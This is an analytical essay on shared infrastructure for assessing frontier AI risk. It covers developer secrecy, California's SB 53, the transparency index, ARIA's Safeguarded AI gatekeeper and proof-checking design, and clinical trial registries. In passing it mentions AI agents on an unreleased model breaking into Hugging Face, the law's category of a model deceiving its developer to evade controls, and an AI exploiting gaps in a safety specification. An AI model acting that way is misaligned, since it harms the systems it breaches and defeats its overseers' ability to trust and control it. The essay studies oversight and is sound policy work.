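# Shared and open infrastructure for AI risk assessment: precedents, legitimacy and capture

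## What AI developers keep secret and what shared infrastructure could change

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before releasing a model, they normally run evaluations, which are tests of what the model can do, what it tends to do and what its safeguards stop it from doing. One evaluation might test whether the model helps a novice make a pathogen, and another whether it can break into a computer network. Staff then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Nearly all of this happens in private, and outsiders learn about it mostly from the "system card" or "model card" that the company writes about its own model.

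In medicine, internet security, insurance and banking, some organisations knew more about a danger than the people exposed to it. Each field responded by building a shared system, such as a registry, a public log, a review commission or a common test. Whether something similar could work for AI, and who would have the right to run it, depends a good deal on what developers withhold and whether they have good reasons.

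### What developers withhold, and why

AI developers sometimes appear to be withholding information that they never produced. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, so a developer that doesn't give outsiders such a list may not have one.

No company spends that much on computing power without a training plan, which covers the data, the scale of the run and the abilities the company hopes to get. Companies withhold these plans because of competition. That is a good reason to hide the recipe itself, because a rival who read it would save the cost of working it out, but a much weaker reason to hide that a very large run is about to begin. Liability also explains the secrecy, though it gives no one else a reason to approve of it. A list of training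 sources can show who might sue, and Anthropic settled one copyright case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

A newer worry is the internal use of unreleased models. Arnold and Llerena argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that developers will be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models, that these models will often be more capable than any on sale, and that staff may run them with fewer safeguards. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents built partly on an unreleased model had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test. A company can have fair reasons to hide a planned launch from rivals and to avoid revealing to thieves which model is worth stealing, but neither concern rules out a confidential report to a government office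 with decent security.

The risk of misuse is a serious reason to keep some evaluation results secret. The full record of a biological-weapons test would contain the answers that worked, so publishing it would give readers the same dangerous help the test was meant to detect. Published test questions also end up in the training data of later models, after which a high score means little. But the overall score, the number of attempts and the test conditions (such as whether the model had tools or the company had switched off its filters) reveal far less, and nobody can interpret the result without them.

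Developers have a good security reason to keep quiet about an incident while the vulnerability behind it is still open. After it is fixed, their remaining reasons are mostly embarrassment and fear of lawsuits. Arnold and Llerena point out that as long as reporting is voluntary, companies that share details attract more scrutiny than companies that don't, which gives companies a reason to withhold them.

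Whether companies should disclose their safeguards is harder to decide. Explaining exactly how a filter recognises dangerous requests helps attackers evade it, and explaining how model weights are protected helps thieves copy these numerical parameters. Publishing failure rates carries a different risk, because it might steer attackers towards the weakest company, but it also gives that company a reason to improve.

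The case for secrecy is weakest for the reasoning behind a release decision. Suppose the tests were ambiguous, two teams disagreed, and executives released the model anyway. A memo recording this would help regulators and other developers who face the same judgement, but it would also help lawyers suing the company. The one respectable argument for keeping it private is that staff who expect publication write blander memos.

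Most of the good reasons for secrecy justify keeping something from a particular audience for a particular time. Developers may want to keep information from rivals or from people who would misuse it, but neither concern rules out a vetted inspector who reads the record and publishes only a conclusion, assuming the inspector can keep a secret, which is not guaranteed. Liability is different because it is a motive for hiding things from the people who might impose consequences.

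### What outsiders get now

The most systematic measure of what companies publish is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic scorecard that began in 2023. A foundation model is trained on broad data, and people can adapt it to many tasks. For the December 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from the sources of training data to protection for whistleblowers. The average was 40.69. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney got 14. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36.

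Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models and the economic effects. Most published some evaluations of capability and risk but said little about their methods, often too little for anyone else to rerun the tests.

The average score on Stanford CRFM's Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Part of the fall reflects stricter criteria. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team changed the indicators for the first time and raised the bar for several of them, so the 2024 and 2025 averages are not directly comparable. But companies also became less open in some respects. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, and the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report dropped from 74% to 30%.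 The index measures disclosure rather than safety, so a company could score well by publishing a great deal about a reckless product.

California has made some of these voluntary practices mandatory. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, and a year later he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It took effect on 1 January 2026, though some provisions take effect a year later, according to the National Law Review. *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. The law concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must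 involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

| What a developer might withhold | What SB 53 requires | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Training plans | Nothing | Nobody outside |
| Unreleased models in internal use | A summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | California's Office of Emergency Services |
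| Evaluation results | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, by the time of release | The public |
| Incidents | A report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour case; from 2027 the legislature and governor get an anonymised yearly summary |
| Safeguards | A framework describing the general approach, and a summary of the steps taken for each model | The public |
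| Reasoning behind a release | A description of how reviews feed into the decision | The public, though only for the procedure and not for the particular decision |

Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each kind of redaction, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law gives no outside body a routine right to read that text. It also omits the vetoed bill's requirement for independent audits.

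The duty to report incidents is narrow. Arnold and Llerena point out that three of the four reportable kinds of incident require actual harm, and that New York and Illinois have adopted the same definition. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A company would often need an investigation to find out whether all these conditions hold. At a hearing in August 2026, a state official said the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold", as Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported. OpenAI has since asked California to extend the law to models in training or under evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

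It is hard for outsiders to tell whether the law is being enforced. Only the attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released its model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this, and the attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could neither confirm nor deny any investigation. At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

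A more generous reading is that SB 53 is meant as a first step. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Ziosi and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and elsewhere describe a bargain in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and public bodies check their claims. They add that California still has to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. That seems right, and it is a large omission, because the law currently provides much more for companies' self-management and disclosure than for public checks on their claims.

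The European Union has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Makers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter give the European Commission's AI Office a safety framework, a report on each model and reports of serious incidents. The public may get only summaries, and only where publishing them helps to manage the risk. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher on transparency than other companies, mostly on matters such as usage policies. This may be because more open companies were more willing to sign.

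### Shared infrastructure and the right to run it

Shared infrastructure means the tools, records, tests, models or standing institutions that several parties use to assess risk, whoever owns them. California's incident-reporting channel is one example. The transparency index is another, because companies, journalists and legislators can all use the same list of indicators.

Who will pay for shared infrastructure depends on what kind of good it is. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, apply two standard economic criteria: whether one party's use leaves less for others, and whether anyone can exclude outsiders. A public good, such as a stable climate, is open to everybody and is not depleted by use. A club good, such as a satellite network, is not depleted either, but its members can exclude outsiders. A published safety test would be a public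 good, and an incident database open only to paying developers would be a club good. Public goods attract free riders. Each company bears the whole cost of its own safety work while its competitors share the benefit, so all of them do less than they jointly should. A club can solve this by charging for entry, but it is then likely to exclude the people at risk from the technology.

Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety work also makes models more capable, so sharing it with everyone can increase risk as well as reduce it. Advocates of openness tend to overlook this.

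Funding an institution does not give it legitimacy, which is the standing to make decisions that others should accept. People can judge legitimacy by who takes part, how the institution proceeds and what it achieves. Participation in the transparency index is limited. Academics run it with an advisory board and companies can comment, but the general public has no role. The procedure is better, because the criteria are published and companies can respond. The results are mixed. In 2024 every company that the team had also assessed in 2023 published something new, but in 2025 many companies stopped answering. This is probably enough legitimacy for a scorecard that companies are free to ignore, but a body with the power to block a release would need much more.

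Capture happens when a public or shared body's decisions steadily shift towards the interests of the organisations it exists to check. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". If the companies alone wrote that consensus, and it matched their existing practices every year, that would be capture even if nobody had broken a rule. Job moves are a common warning sign but weak evidence on their own. *Trust but Verify* discloses in its notes that contributors have since gone to the Office of Emergency Services, Anthropic and OpenAI. One member of the index team joined Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores, and a colleague independently reviewed his contributions.

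Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. A developer would be accountable if it ignored its own published framework and had to defend itself in a suit by California's attorney general. Posting a frank account of its mistakes is welcome transparency, but it isn't accountability, because the developer doesn't have to answer to such a body.

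People also use "open" for largely unrelated permissions. A system is open to read if anyone can see what is in it, as with the safety frameworks that SB 53 makes companies publish. It is open to contribute if anyone can add to it. California's incident channel is open to contribute because it accepts reports from members of the public, but it is not open to read because developers' incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. A system is open to audit if some outsiders can check its contents against what happened, for instance by rerunning an evaluation with the original code and prompts.

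Releasing a model's weights reveals little about where its data came from or how the company tested it. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all released the weights of the flagship models that Wan and colleagues assessed, and the three companies still averaged only 30 out of 100. A record can also be audited without being public, if an inspector has access to confidential files.

### When silence pays

A simple model from the economics of disclosure shows what shared infrastructure might change. Suppose each firm's safety practices have a quality *q*, and that *q* is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across firms. Only the firm knows its own *q*. It can prove its quality to outsiders at a cost *c*, which covers running the tests, writing them up and giving away some secrets. If it stays silent, outsiders value it at the average quality of all the silent firms.

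Let *c* be 0.3 and start with everyone silent, so that outsiders value each firm at 0.5. A firm of quality 0.9 nets 0.6 by proving it, which beats 0.5, so it discloses, and so does every firm above 0.8. The silent firms now run from 0 to 0.8 and average 0.4. That makes disclosure worthwhile for firms above 0.7, whose departure pulls the average down to 0.35, and so on in shrinking steps. The process stops at a threshold *t* where a firm does equally well either way:

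$$t - c = \frac{t}{2}, \quad \text{so} \quad t = 2c.$$

With *c* at 0.3, firms below 0.6 stay silent. With *c* at 0.1, only firms below 0.2 do. (At 0.5 or above, nobody discloses at all.)

Shared infrastructure works by lowering *c*. A common test spares each company from designing and defending its own, a standard form cuts the paperwork, and a trusted inspector reduces the loss of trade secrets. In the example, the share of firms that stay silent falls from 60% to 20%. Silence also becomes more informative. Outsiders now value a silent firm at 0.1 instead of 0.3, because the much better firms that used to be silent now disclose. The worst firms stay silent as long as *c* is above zero, but when *c* is low, outsiders can identify them by their silence.

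All of this assumes that outsiders lower their estimate of a firm's quality when it stays silent, and often they may not. Suppose they still treat every silent firm as average, with a quality of 0.5. Then a firm discloses only if its quality exceeds 0.5 + *c*. Cutting the disclosure cost *c* from 0.3 to 0.1 lowers the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6, but even if disclosure were free, only the top half of firms would disclose. If customers ignore safety altogether, no firm will pay to prove that it is safe.

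The index gives some evidence that the real situation is close to this. Wan and colleagues suggest that the big developers cluster in the middle because they want to avoid a very low rank and gain little from a high one. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored considerably better, perhaps because business customers ask harder questions than consumers do, though the index cannot show that this is the cause. Scrutiny can also discourage openness. If tests and paperwork add 0.1 to *c* and the unwelcome attention that follows candour adds another 0.2, then *c* is 0.3 again and the shared test has brought no benefit.

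The model also fails for dangerous disclosures, but for a different reason, which is that *c* counts only the firm's own losses. When a company publishes a method for getting round a safeguard, the harm falls mostly on other people, and making publication cheaper and easier increases that harm. Shared infrastructure is useful here for giving a few people with clearance access to the information, so its success can't be measured by how much reaches the public.

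The model also assumes that a firm knows its own quality, but a developer can choose not to find out. SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company must report only the assessments it carries out, and the law sets no minimum for what they must contain, the company has an incentive to do them badly or skip them. A shared test lowers the cost of an assessment, but a company may still prefer not to run one.

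Finally, disclosure separates good firms from bad ones only if firms have to prove their claims. If a firm of quality 0.2 can claim 0.9 without penalty, every firm will claim 0.9, and sensible outsiders will go back to valuing them all at 0.5. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. But the maximum penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to count as a large frontier developer, and it applies only if somebody discovers the falsehood. Even honest numbers can be impossible to interpret. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so a reader cannot tell a capable model from one trained on the answers. A better reporting form would not fix this unless someone outside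 the company could also check the training data.

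## ARIA's Safeguarded AI: a shared toolkit for modelling plans and risks

Outsiders would need to trust AI companies much less if they could state their safety claims in a form anyone could check, such as a mathematical proof. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, is paying for the most direct attempt to build shared tools for this. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has £59 million, and its open-source tools should let large numbers of AI agents write mathematical models of important systems and prove those systems safe.

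David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, hoped not only to build tools but also that rival companies and governments would agree to let powerful AI act only after a "gatekeeper" had checked its plan against agreed limits on risk. ARIA no longer expects that agreement soon, but the original design still describes in detail how people might assess an AI system's plans together.

### From an open agency to a gatekeeper

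In December 2022, Dalrymple, who posts online as davidad, proposed dividing the work of a very powerful AI system between many parts that people could inspect separately. His proposal, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, took the term "open agency" from Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford who argued against merging planning, decision-making, performance, reporting and auditing into one opaque process. These roles would be separate, but one very capable model could in principle fill several of them.

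In Dalrymple's version, some AI services would build a world model, which is a mathematical description of the part of the world where the system will act. Other services would help people express what they want in the same formal language. A version-control system, like those programmers use for code, would record who had reviewed each piece of the model and which disagreements experts had agreed to leave unresolved. An AI would then search for policies that did well in the model, and a "bargaining solver" would pick a compromise between the stakeholders. The stakeholders would decide whether to deploy it, perhaps by weighted majority vote. This arrangement is attractive because someone could dispute a fact in the model without reopening the argument about what people want.

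Dalrymple's 2022 plan was for a single system that would protect humanity from other dangerous AI, possibly by building infrastructure on a planetary scale. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), which set out the ARIA programme, instead proposed separate gatekeepers for narrower jobs, such as balancing an electricity grid or managing a supply chain.

Dalrymple argued that ordinary evaluations cannot justify much confidence. An evaluator can ask a model only a finite set of questions. A dangerous answer proves there is a problem, but harmless answers prove little, because users will ask other questions and connect the model to software the evaluator never tried. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that covered every starting condition in an infinite family. Testing cannot provide that. A proof can, but only if someone has first written down a mathematical model to which the proof applies.

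### How a gatekeeper would check a plan

Suppose a grid operator keeps 2,000 megawatts of reserve power ready every evening in case something breaks, and an AI proposes to keep only 1,000 and save the cost of the rest. (Dalrymple lists grid balancing as a possible demonstration, but the numbers here are invented.)

Engineers and AI assistants start by writing the world model. This one includes two possible failures, of a large power station and of a cable from a neighbouring country, either of which would remove 1,000 megawatts. The engineers estimate from long records that the power station has a 1% chance of failing each evening. The cable is new, so they will only say that its chance of failure is between 0.5% and 2%. Dalrymple wanted a modelling language that could express a range like this, so that nobody had to guess a single number and a proof could cover the worst case. Teams of people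 would audit the model, because every later step depends on it.

Next, the stakeholders set an acceptable probability of harm. Dalrymple's sample specification limits the chance that the AI injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. On this grid, doing nothing means keeping 2,000 megawatts, which is enough to cover both failures at once, so every blackout in the model counts against the AI. Suppose the stakeholders accept a blackout on at most one evening in 2,000, or roughly one every five and a half years.

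The AI now submits its controller with a proof. If the operator keeps 1,000 megawatts, the lights go out only when the station and the cable fail on the same evening. If the two failures are independent, the probability is at most

$$0.01 \times 0.02 = 0.0002,$$

or one evening in 5,000, which is within the limit.

Finally, a small program checks the proof line by line. Finding a proof can be very hard while checking it is fairly easy, just as multiplying two large primes is much easier than recovering them from their product. Stakeholders need to trust the checker rather than the AI that found the proof, and the checker should be simple enough for people to verify.

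A real grid changes from second to second, so its certificate would have to cover whole sequences of events. One type that Dalrymple mentions is based on a supermartingale, a quantity that never rises on average. The AI looks for a function *V* that gives every state of the grid a score. The score is never negative, it is at least 1 in any blackout, and while the controller is running it never rises on average from one step to the next. From these properties it follows that

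$$P(\text{a blackout ever happens}) \le V(x_0),$$

where $x_0$ is the state in which the grid starts. If the starting score is 0.0002, so is the upper limit on the probability of a blackout. An AI might need an enormous search to find a suitable *V*, but the checker only has to confirm that it has the three properties.

The checks would continue after deployment. A monitor would compare incoming data with the model, and a more cautious backup controller would take over when the system could no longer verify the main one.

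The weak point of the grid proof is its assumption that the cable and the power station fail independently, since a storm could easily bring down both. Without that assumption, the worst case is blackouts on 1% of evenings, or three to four a year, and the plan fails badly. The checker would accept either calculation, because each follows correctly from its assumptions, so someone who knows about storms has to judge whether independence is a reasonable assumption.

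This is still better than having to trust the AI, because an outside engineer can read and dispute an assumption about storms but not the billions of parameters in a neural network. But the proof replaces only part of expert review, and the rest is much like what Florida's reviewers do when they examine insurers' private hurricane models.

### Why rivals might agree to use it

A gatekeeper protects nobody if the most dangerous developers ignore it. Dalrymple's thesis therefore includes a game between two rivals, which could be companies or countries. Each either restricts its most powerful AI to systems with proven safety limits or races ahead by ordinary means. The outcome depends largely on how many years of research the safe route needs, *T*, and on how much of unrestricted AI's economic value the safe route provides in the meantime, $\alpha_0$. After *T* years the restriction ends and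 the full value becomes available. The share of the total value that the safe route keeps is then

$$\alpha = \alpha_0(1-\gamma^T) + \gamma^T, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{1.0533},$$

where $\gamma$ discounts each year of delay at the 5.33% US interest rate of the time. With 10 years and 16.9%, this gives the 66% that Dalrymple reports.

This summary of the rest of the game leaves out some small terms. Winning the race without an accident is worth 1, and an accident is worth 0. Dalrymple gives ordinary methods a 50% chance of an accident, which he describes as the "least confident" assumption rather than a forecast. A player who races against a restrained rival will almost certainly win, so racing has an expected payoff of 0.5. If both race, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.25. If both hold back, each gets α. A player who holds back alone gets almost nothing.

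When α is below 0.25, both players prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, which game theorists call deadlock. Between 0.25 and 0.5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would gain from mutual restraint but each does better by racing. Above 0.5, it is a stag hunt, in which a player who expects the other to hold back does best by holding back too. The boundaries are almost the same in the full model.

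| Situation | Years needed | Value kept meanwhile | Overall share α | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How players saw the safe route in 2024 | 30 | 3% | 23% | Deadlock |
| How they would see it after a successful programme | 13 | 6% | 54% | Stag hunt |
| What would actually be true after a successful programme | 10 | 16.9% | 66% | Stag hunt |

(The thesis gives the value kept in the last row as 20%, 16.9% and 16.6% in different places. The type of game is the same for all three.)

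On this theory, ARIA could change rivals' behaviour without any power over them, by showing that the safe route is shorter and more profitable than they think. The model supports a weaker conclusion than it first seems to. In a stag hunt, mutual racing is also stable, because nobody wants to hold back alone. With α at 54%, a player should hold back only if it is nearly 90% sure its rival will too. With α at 66%, it still needs to be about 60% sure.

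The result also depends on how dangerous the players think ordinary AI is, and better proof tools would not settle disagreements about that. A player who puts the chance of an accident at 10% expects a payoff of 0.9 from racing against a restrained rival, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma even when α is 66%. In Dalrymple's own sensitivity test, the game likewise becomes more cooperative as the assumed chance of an accident rises.

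### Open tools and closed machine learning

Rivals would also need to check that the other side was keeping its commitments, which is one reason Dalrymple wanted the tools to be open. He pictured the modelling language and proof checker as a platform on which countries or companies could verify certificates from one another's AI systems. Ownership claims by several companies would hinder this, so ARIA asked for open-source code, open-access papers and a promise not to use any patents aggressively, which would make the toolkit a public good in the economic sense.

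Dalrymple wanted more secrecy for the machine learning research, which would train AI systems to write the models, find the proofs and control the grid. Much of it would "not be public by default". He thought a successful project would make accidents rarer but misuse easier, because a method for making AI reliably meet any specification would also work for a malicious one. ARIA planned to fund a single UK organisation with strict confidentiality agreements and strong protection against leaks. A "diverse board" would decide what to release, so whoever appointed it would have had considerable influence over those decisions. The board's sole mission would be to ensure that AI's expected benefits to humanity substantially exceeded its risks.

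ARIA never made that award. Interviewed for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he had expected. He thought many of the abilities the project was supposed to develop would soon arrive anyway, and he had come to expect that no applicant would be good enough to select. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping. The agency did so shortly before applications closed and moved the £18 million to the open toolkit.

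ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for grids, supply chains and other physical systems. It explained that the programme had hoped to offer a safer alternative to general-purpose chat systems, and that this relied on developers not making high-risk AI openly available, but they did. If customers can rent a powerful model without a gatekeeper, the gatekeeper restrains only those who choose to use it.

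Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, succeeded Dalrymple, and he became its technical adviser. In May 2026 she wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely". The programme would concentrate instead on making society more resilient. This was a large retreat from the original timetable. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, a 2023 explanation by Gabin Kolly and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie that Dalrymple proofread, included his roadmap, in which he sought commitments from leading AI companies by 2025, or 2028 at the latest, and an international consortium by 2029.

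The programme now focuses on cybersecurity, and ARIA is putting £22 million into eight projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. There is good evidence that mathematical proofs can make software more secure. In an earlier programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, engineers mathematically verified critical pieces of software, including the core of an operating system. The verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines, including a manned helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who led that work, now runs ARIA. The main obstacle has been the effort of writing proofs, which rises steeply with the size of the software. ARIA hopes AI can do most of that work.

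The earlier projects on physical systems are continuing to their scheduled end. A team from the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built models of how those chains operate. This is useful groundwork, but it is far from showing that a gatekeeper would get more medicine to patients safely.

The toolkit does not give outsiders access to a frontier developer's training plans or the reasoning behind its releases. ARIA funds research and cannot compel a company to submit anything, and a different public body, the UK AI Security Institute, is responsible for testing the companies' models. The toolkit could still reduce secrecy indirectly. Ammann wants certificates that a regulator or customer could check without seeing the sensitive information behind them. If these worked, disclosure would be less risky for a company, because it could prove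 that its software met a standard without revealing how it was built. The recipient would still need good reason to believe that the proof applied to the version in use. Ammann lists this among the open problems.

### Whether the world fits in a model

The storm in the grid example illustrates the most common technical objection, that people learn little from a proof about a model if the model is wrong. Kolly and Segerie liked the 2022 plan but doubted several parts of it. A sufficient world model might need a large share of human knowledge, much of it in a form that no computer can use. It would have to join theories that work at very different scales, since nobody can simulate a whole room molecule by molecule. Experts checking it would also have to understand very difficult mathematics. A researcher who helped develop the relevant theory of uncertainty claimed that only three people in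 the world fully understood it.

Dalrymple thought the model would be one of humanity's largest scientific projects but would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. A reviewer of Kolly and Segerie's post found this very implausible, and doubted that the method could prove even a robot factory safe. The reviewer thought the programme had spent too much on mathematical foundations and should have built small prototypes first, because an early failure would be informative and an early success would surprise people.

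A reasonable reply is that the model doesn't need to cover everything. Dalrymple argued that it could leave out physics below the level of chemistry, because a cautious system would avoid risky experiments whose results it could not predict. It doesn't need a full account of human values either. He compared this to listening to music, where people can protect their hearing by keeping the volume below 80 decibels, even if they understand nothing about what is playing.

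The 2024 programme also gave up on modelling the whole world. It looked for applications that scientists already understood in principle, that were reasonably predictable, and that had existing controls to compare against. Software fits these conditions better than almost anything else because its behaviour follows from written rules. I would therefore read the move to cybersecurity as more than a response to urgent threats, since it also takes the programme into a field where the modelling objection is weakest.

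For physical systems the objection is still serious. Davidad expected that if one of the plan's main assumptions was false, people would find out before deployment, making the result "a flop rather than a catastrophe". The grid example suggests otherwise, because the false assumption about storms produces a valid proof and an approved plan. A commenter on his post added that an AI clever enough to find a plan that passes will also tend to exploit any gap in the specification. An AI trying to cut costs will tend to favour plans whose risks the model understates.

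Dalrymple had partly anticipated this. Some of his AI services would search for events that the model allowed but that experts would find very surprising, which could expose a missing storm before anyone relied on the proof. Monitoring might catch the error later, if it showed up in the data before the blackout. Both precautions would help, but neither is a guarantee.

In December 2023 a group of researchers and entrepreneurs proposed a different approach, the Gaia Network, which would not require everyone to agree on a single model. Anyone could publish a model of what they knew best, such as one farm's soil or one company's suppliers, and link it to others like a web page. Competing models of the same thing could coexist, and users would rely on whichever predicted best. Owners could share their conclusions while keeping their data private. The group had already built a prototype for farming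 and conservation projects, but it lacked the payment and trust systems that a large network would need.

Readers had trouble seeing what the network was for. One had read all the linked material and still could not think of an example of someone needing it, and asked how it would improve on building the same tools separately. One of the proposers conceded that joining would bring little or no advantage while the network was small, and suggested building separate applications first. A follow-up essay gave examples, including a plant breeder who borrows estimates from other studies and a food company that tests investments in its supply chain.

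Those are plausible uses for better forecasts, but a gatekeeper has to approve or refuse a plan. Suppose one model on the network links the two grid failures through storms and another treats them as independent. Users can weight the models differently, so they may reach different verdicts on the same plan. Dalrymple's approach can also hold several models, but it avoids this problem by requiring the plan to be safe in all of them. This is cautious, but it lets anyone who can add a sufficiently pessimistic model veto the plan, so someone still has to decide which models count.

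### Who may set the risk limit

Somebody also had to decide on the figure of one blackout in 2,000 evenings. ARIA gave such decisions their own branch of the programme, TA1.4. ARIA (2024) offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams, for up to 18 months from March 2025, and set aside another £1 million for later work on the effects on society. According to its *Safeguarded AI* overview, ARIA is funding six teams with backgrounds in economics, law, policy, the social sciences and practical philosophy. The initial £3.4 million is about 6% of the programme's budget.

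In 2024 Dalrymple expected this branch to produce ways for diverse groups to deliberate about acceptable risks and make "go/no-go decisions" about every deployment, release or publication. Two years later, Ammann presents the main problems as unsolved. One is preference aggregation, or combining what different people want into a single specification even when nobody fully knows their preferences. Another is stewardship, or finding institutions that keep the technology accountable and open to challenge once people depend on it. She also asks who will maintain and govern the open-source toolkit after the programme ends in late 2027. If nobody has a good answer by then, whoever pays the maintainers may govern the toolkit by default.

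Both versions of the programme look to mathematical bargaining for help with aggregation. Suppose cutting the grid's reserve saves £10 million a year, but the extra blackouts cost ordinary customers £2 million and people who depend on medical equipment at home another £2 million. If the savings all go to ordinary customers, they gain £8 million and the patients lose £2 million. The plan would pass a majority vote but break a rule that nobody may end up worse off.

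Compensation could produce a deal, since the total benefit is £6 million. A standard method from the mathematician John Nash chooses the division that maximises the product of the two groups' gains. If *w* is the customers' bargaining weight, $g_c$ their gain and $g_p$ the patients' gain, both in millions of pounds, the problem is

$$\max \; g_c^{\,w}\, g_p^{\,1-w} \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_c + g_p = 6,$$

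and the patients' gain comes out at $6(1-w)$. If the two groups have equal weight, the patients gain £3 million, so customers must pay them £5 million in all. If weight depends on numbers and patients make up 1% of the population, the payment falls to £2.06 million, which barely covers their losses. The formula cannot choose between these weights, and it treats the danger of a failed ventilator as something that money can offset, which some patients would reject outright.

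Kolly and Segerie saw this problem in the original plan. They asked whether the stakeholders would be countries, religions, companies or future generations, how each would be represented, and how anyone would measure their gains and losses. Dalrymple replied that a concrete method for sharing control would make rivals more willing to join a coalition than to race. But he accepted that the plan would also have to say who gets strong bargaining power, and he suggested citizens' assemblies or elected representatives.

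I think that reply works fairly well for a national grid. A country normally has a legislature that can set the limit or give the job to a regulator, and that regulator could use a bargaining calculation to see who would lose from each option. A frontier AI model is a much harder case, because the people who share the risk live in many countries and have no common legislature.

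## Clinical trial registries: publishing the plan before the result

ARIA's certificates would require new mathematics and some agreement on acceptable risk. Medicine has a much easier way to make private plans checkable. Researchers publish what they will measure before a clinical trial starts, so anyone can later compare the plan with the reported results. The largest register is ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US National Library of Medicine, a government body, opened in 2000 and still runs.

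### Missing trials and switched outcomes

Before registries existed, the people who ran a trial could often decide whether anyone else learned the result. Suppose 20 teams test a drug that does nothing. By the usual statistical standard, each has a 5% chance of finding an effect anyway, so on average one of them will. If that effect looks like a benefit and the other 19 teams don't publish, a doctor who reads every published trial will conclude that the drug works, even though nobody has lied. As late as 2015, the Oxford doctor Ben Goldacre wrote in *How to Get All Trials Reported* that the methods and results of trials were routinely kept from doctors, researchers and patients.

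Another problem remains even if every team publishes. A heart trial may record deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and a dozen other outcomes. One of these is supposed to be the primary outcome, on which the trial stands or falls. If no outsider knows which one, the researchers can wait for the data and then promote whichever outcome looks best. For a useless drug and *k* independent outcomes, the chance that at least one looks significant is

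$$1 - 0.95^k.$$

With 14 outcomes, about the average number planned in the trials that Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) examined in *COMPare*, the chance is 51%. The true figure is lower because real outcomes tend to be correlated (people who have heart attacks are also more likely to die, for example), but it is still far above 5%.

### What researchers register

A registry entry describes the trial's purpose and design, who can take part and where, and which primary and secondary outcomes the researchers will measure. Medical journals expect registration before the first patient enrols, while US law allows another 21 days. Researchers can edit the entry later, but the registry dates each version and keeps the old ones. If a team registers deaths within five years as an outcome and changes it to hospital visits within one year just before the trial ends, readers can find both versions.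 They have to trust the registry's operator not to alter the history, a weakness that the public logs for website certificates were designed to remove.

After the trial, the researchers add tables of results. According to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (2026), these cover how many people took part, who they were, the results for each primary and secondary outcome, and any harmful events. The library reviews the submission for quality but does not re-examine the patients. Patients' individual records stay private. Whether a particular trial supports a new drug application also stays private, because that counts as a commercial secret.

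### From the journals' ban to federal law

A 1997 law created the registry and required researchers to register trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases. Registration became normal after 2005, when the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members run several leading journals, began refusing to publish trials that researchers had not registered in advance.

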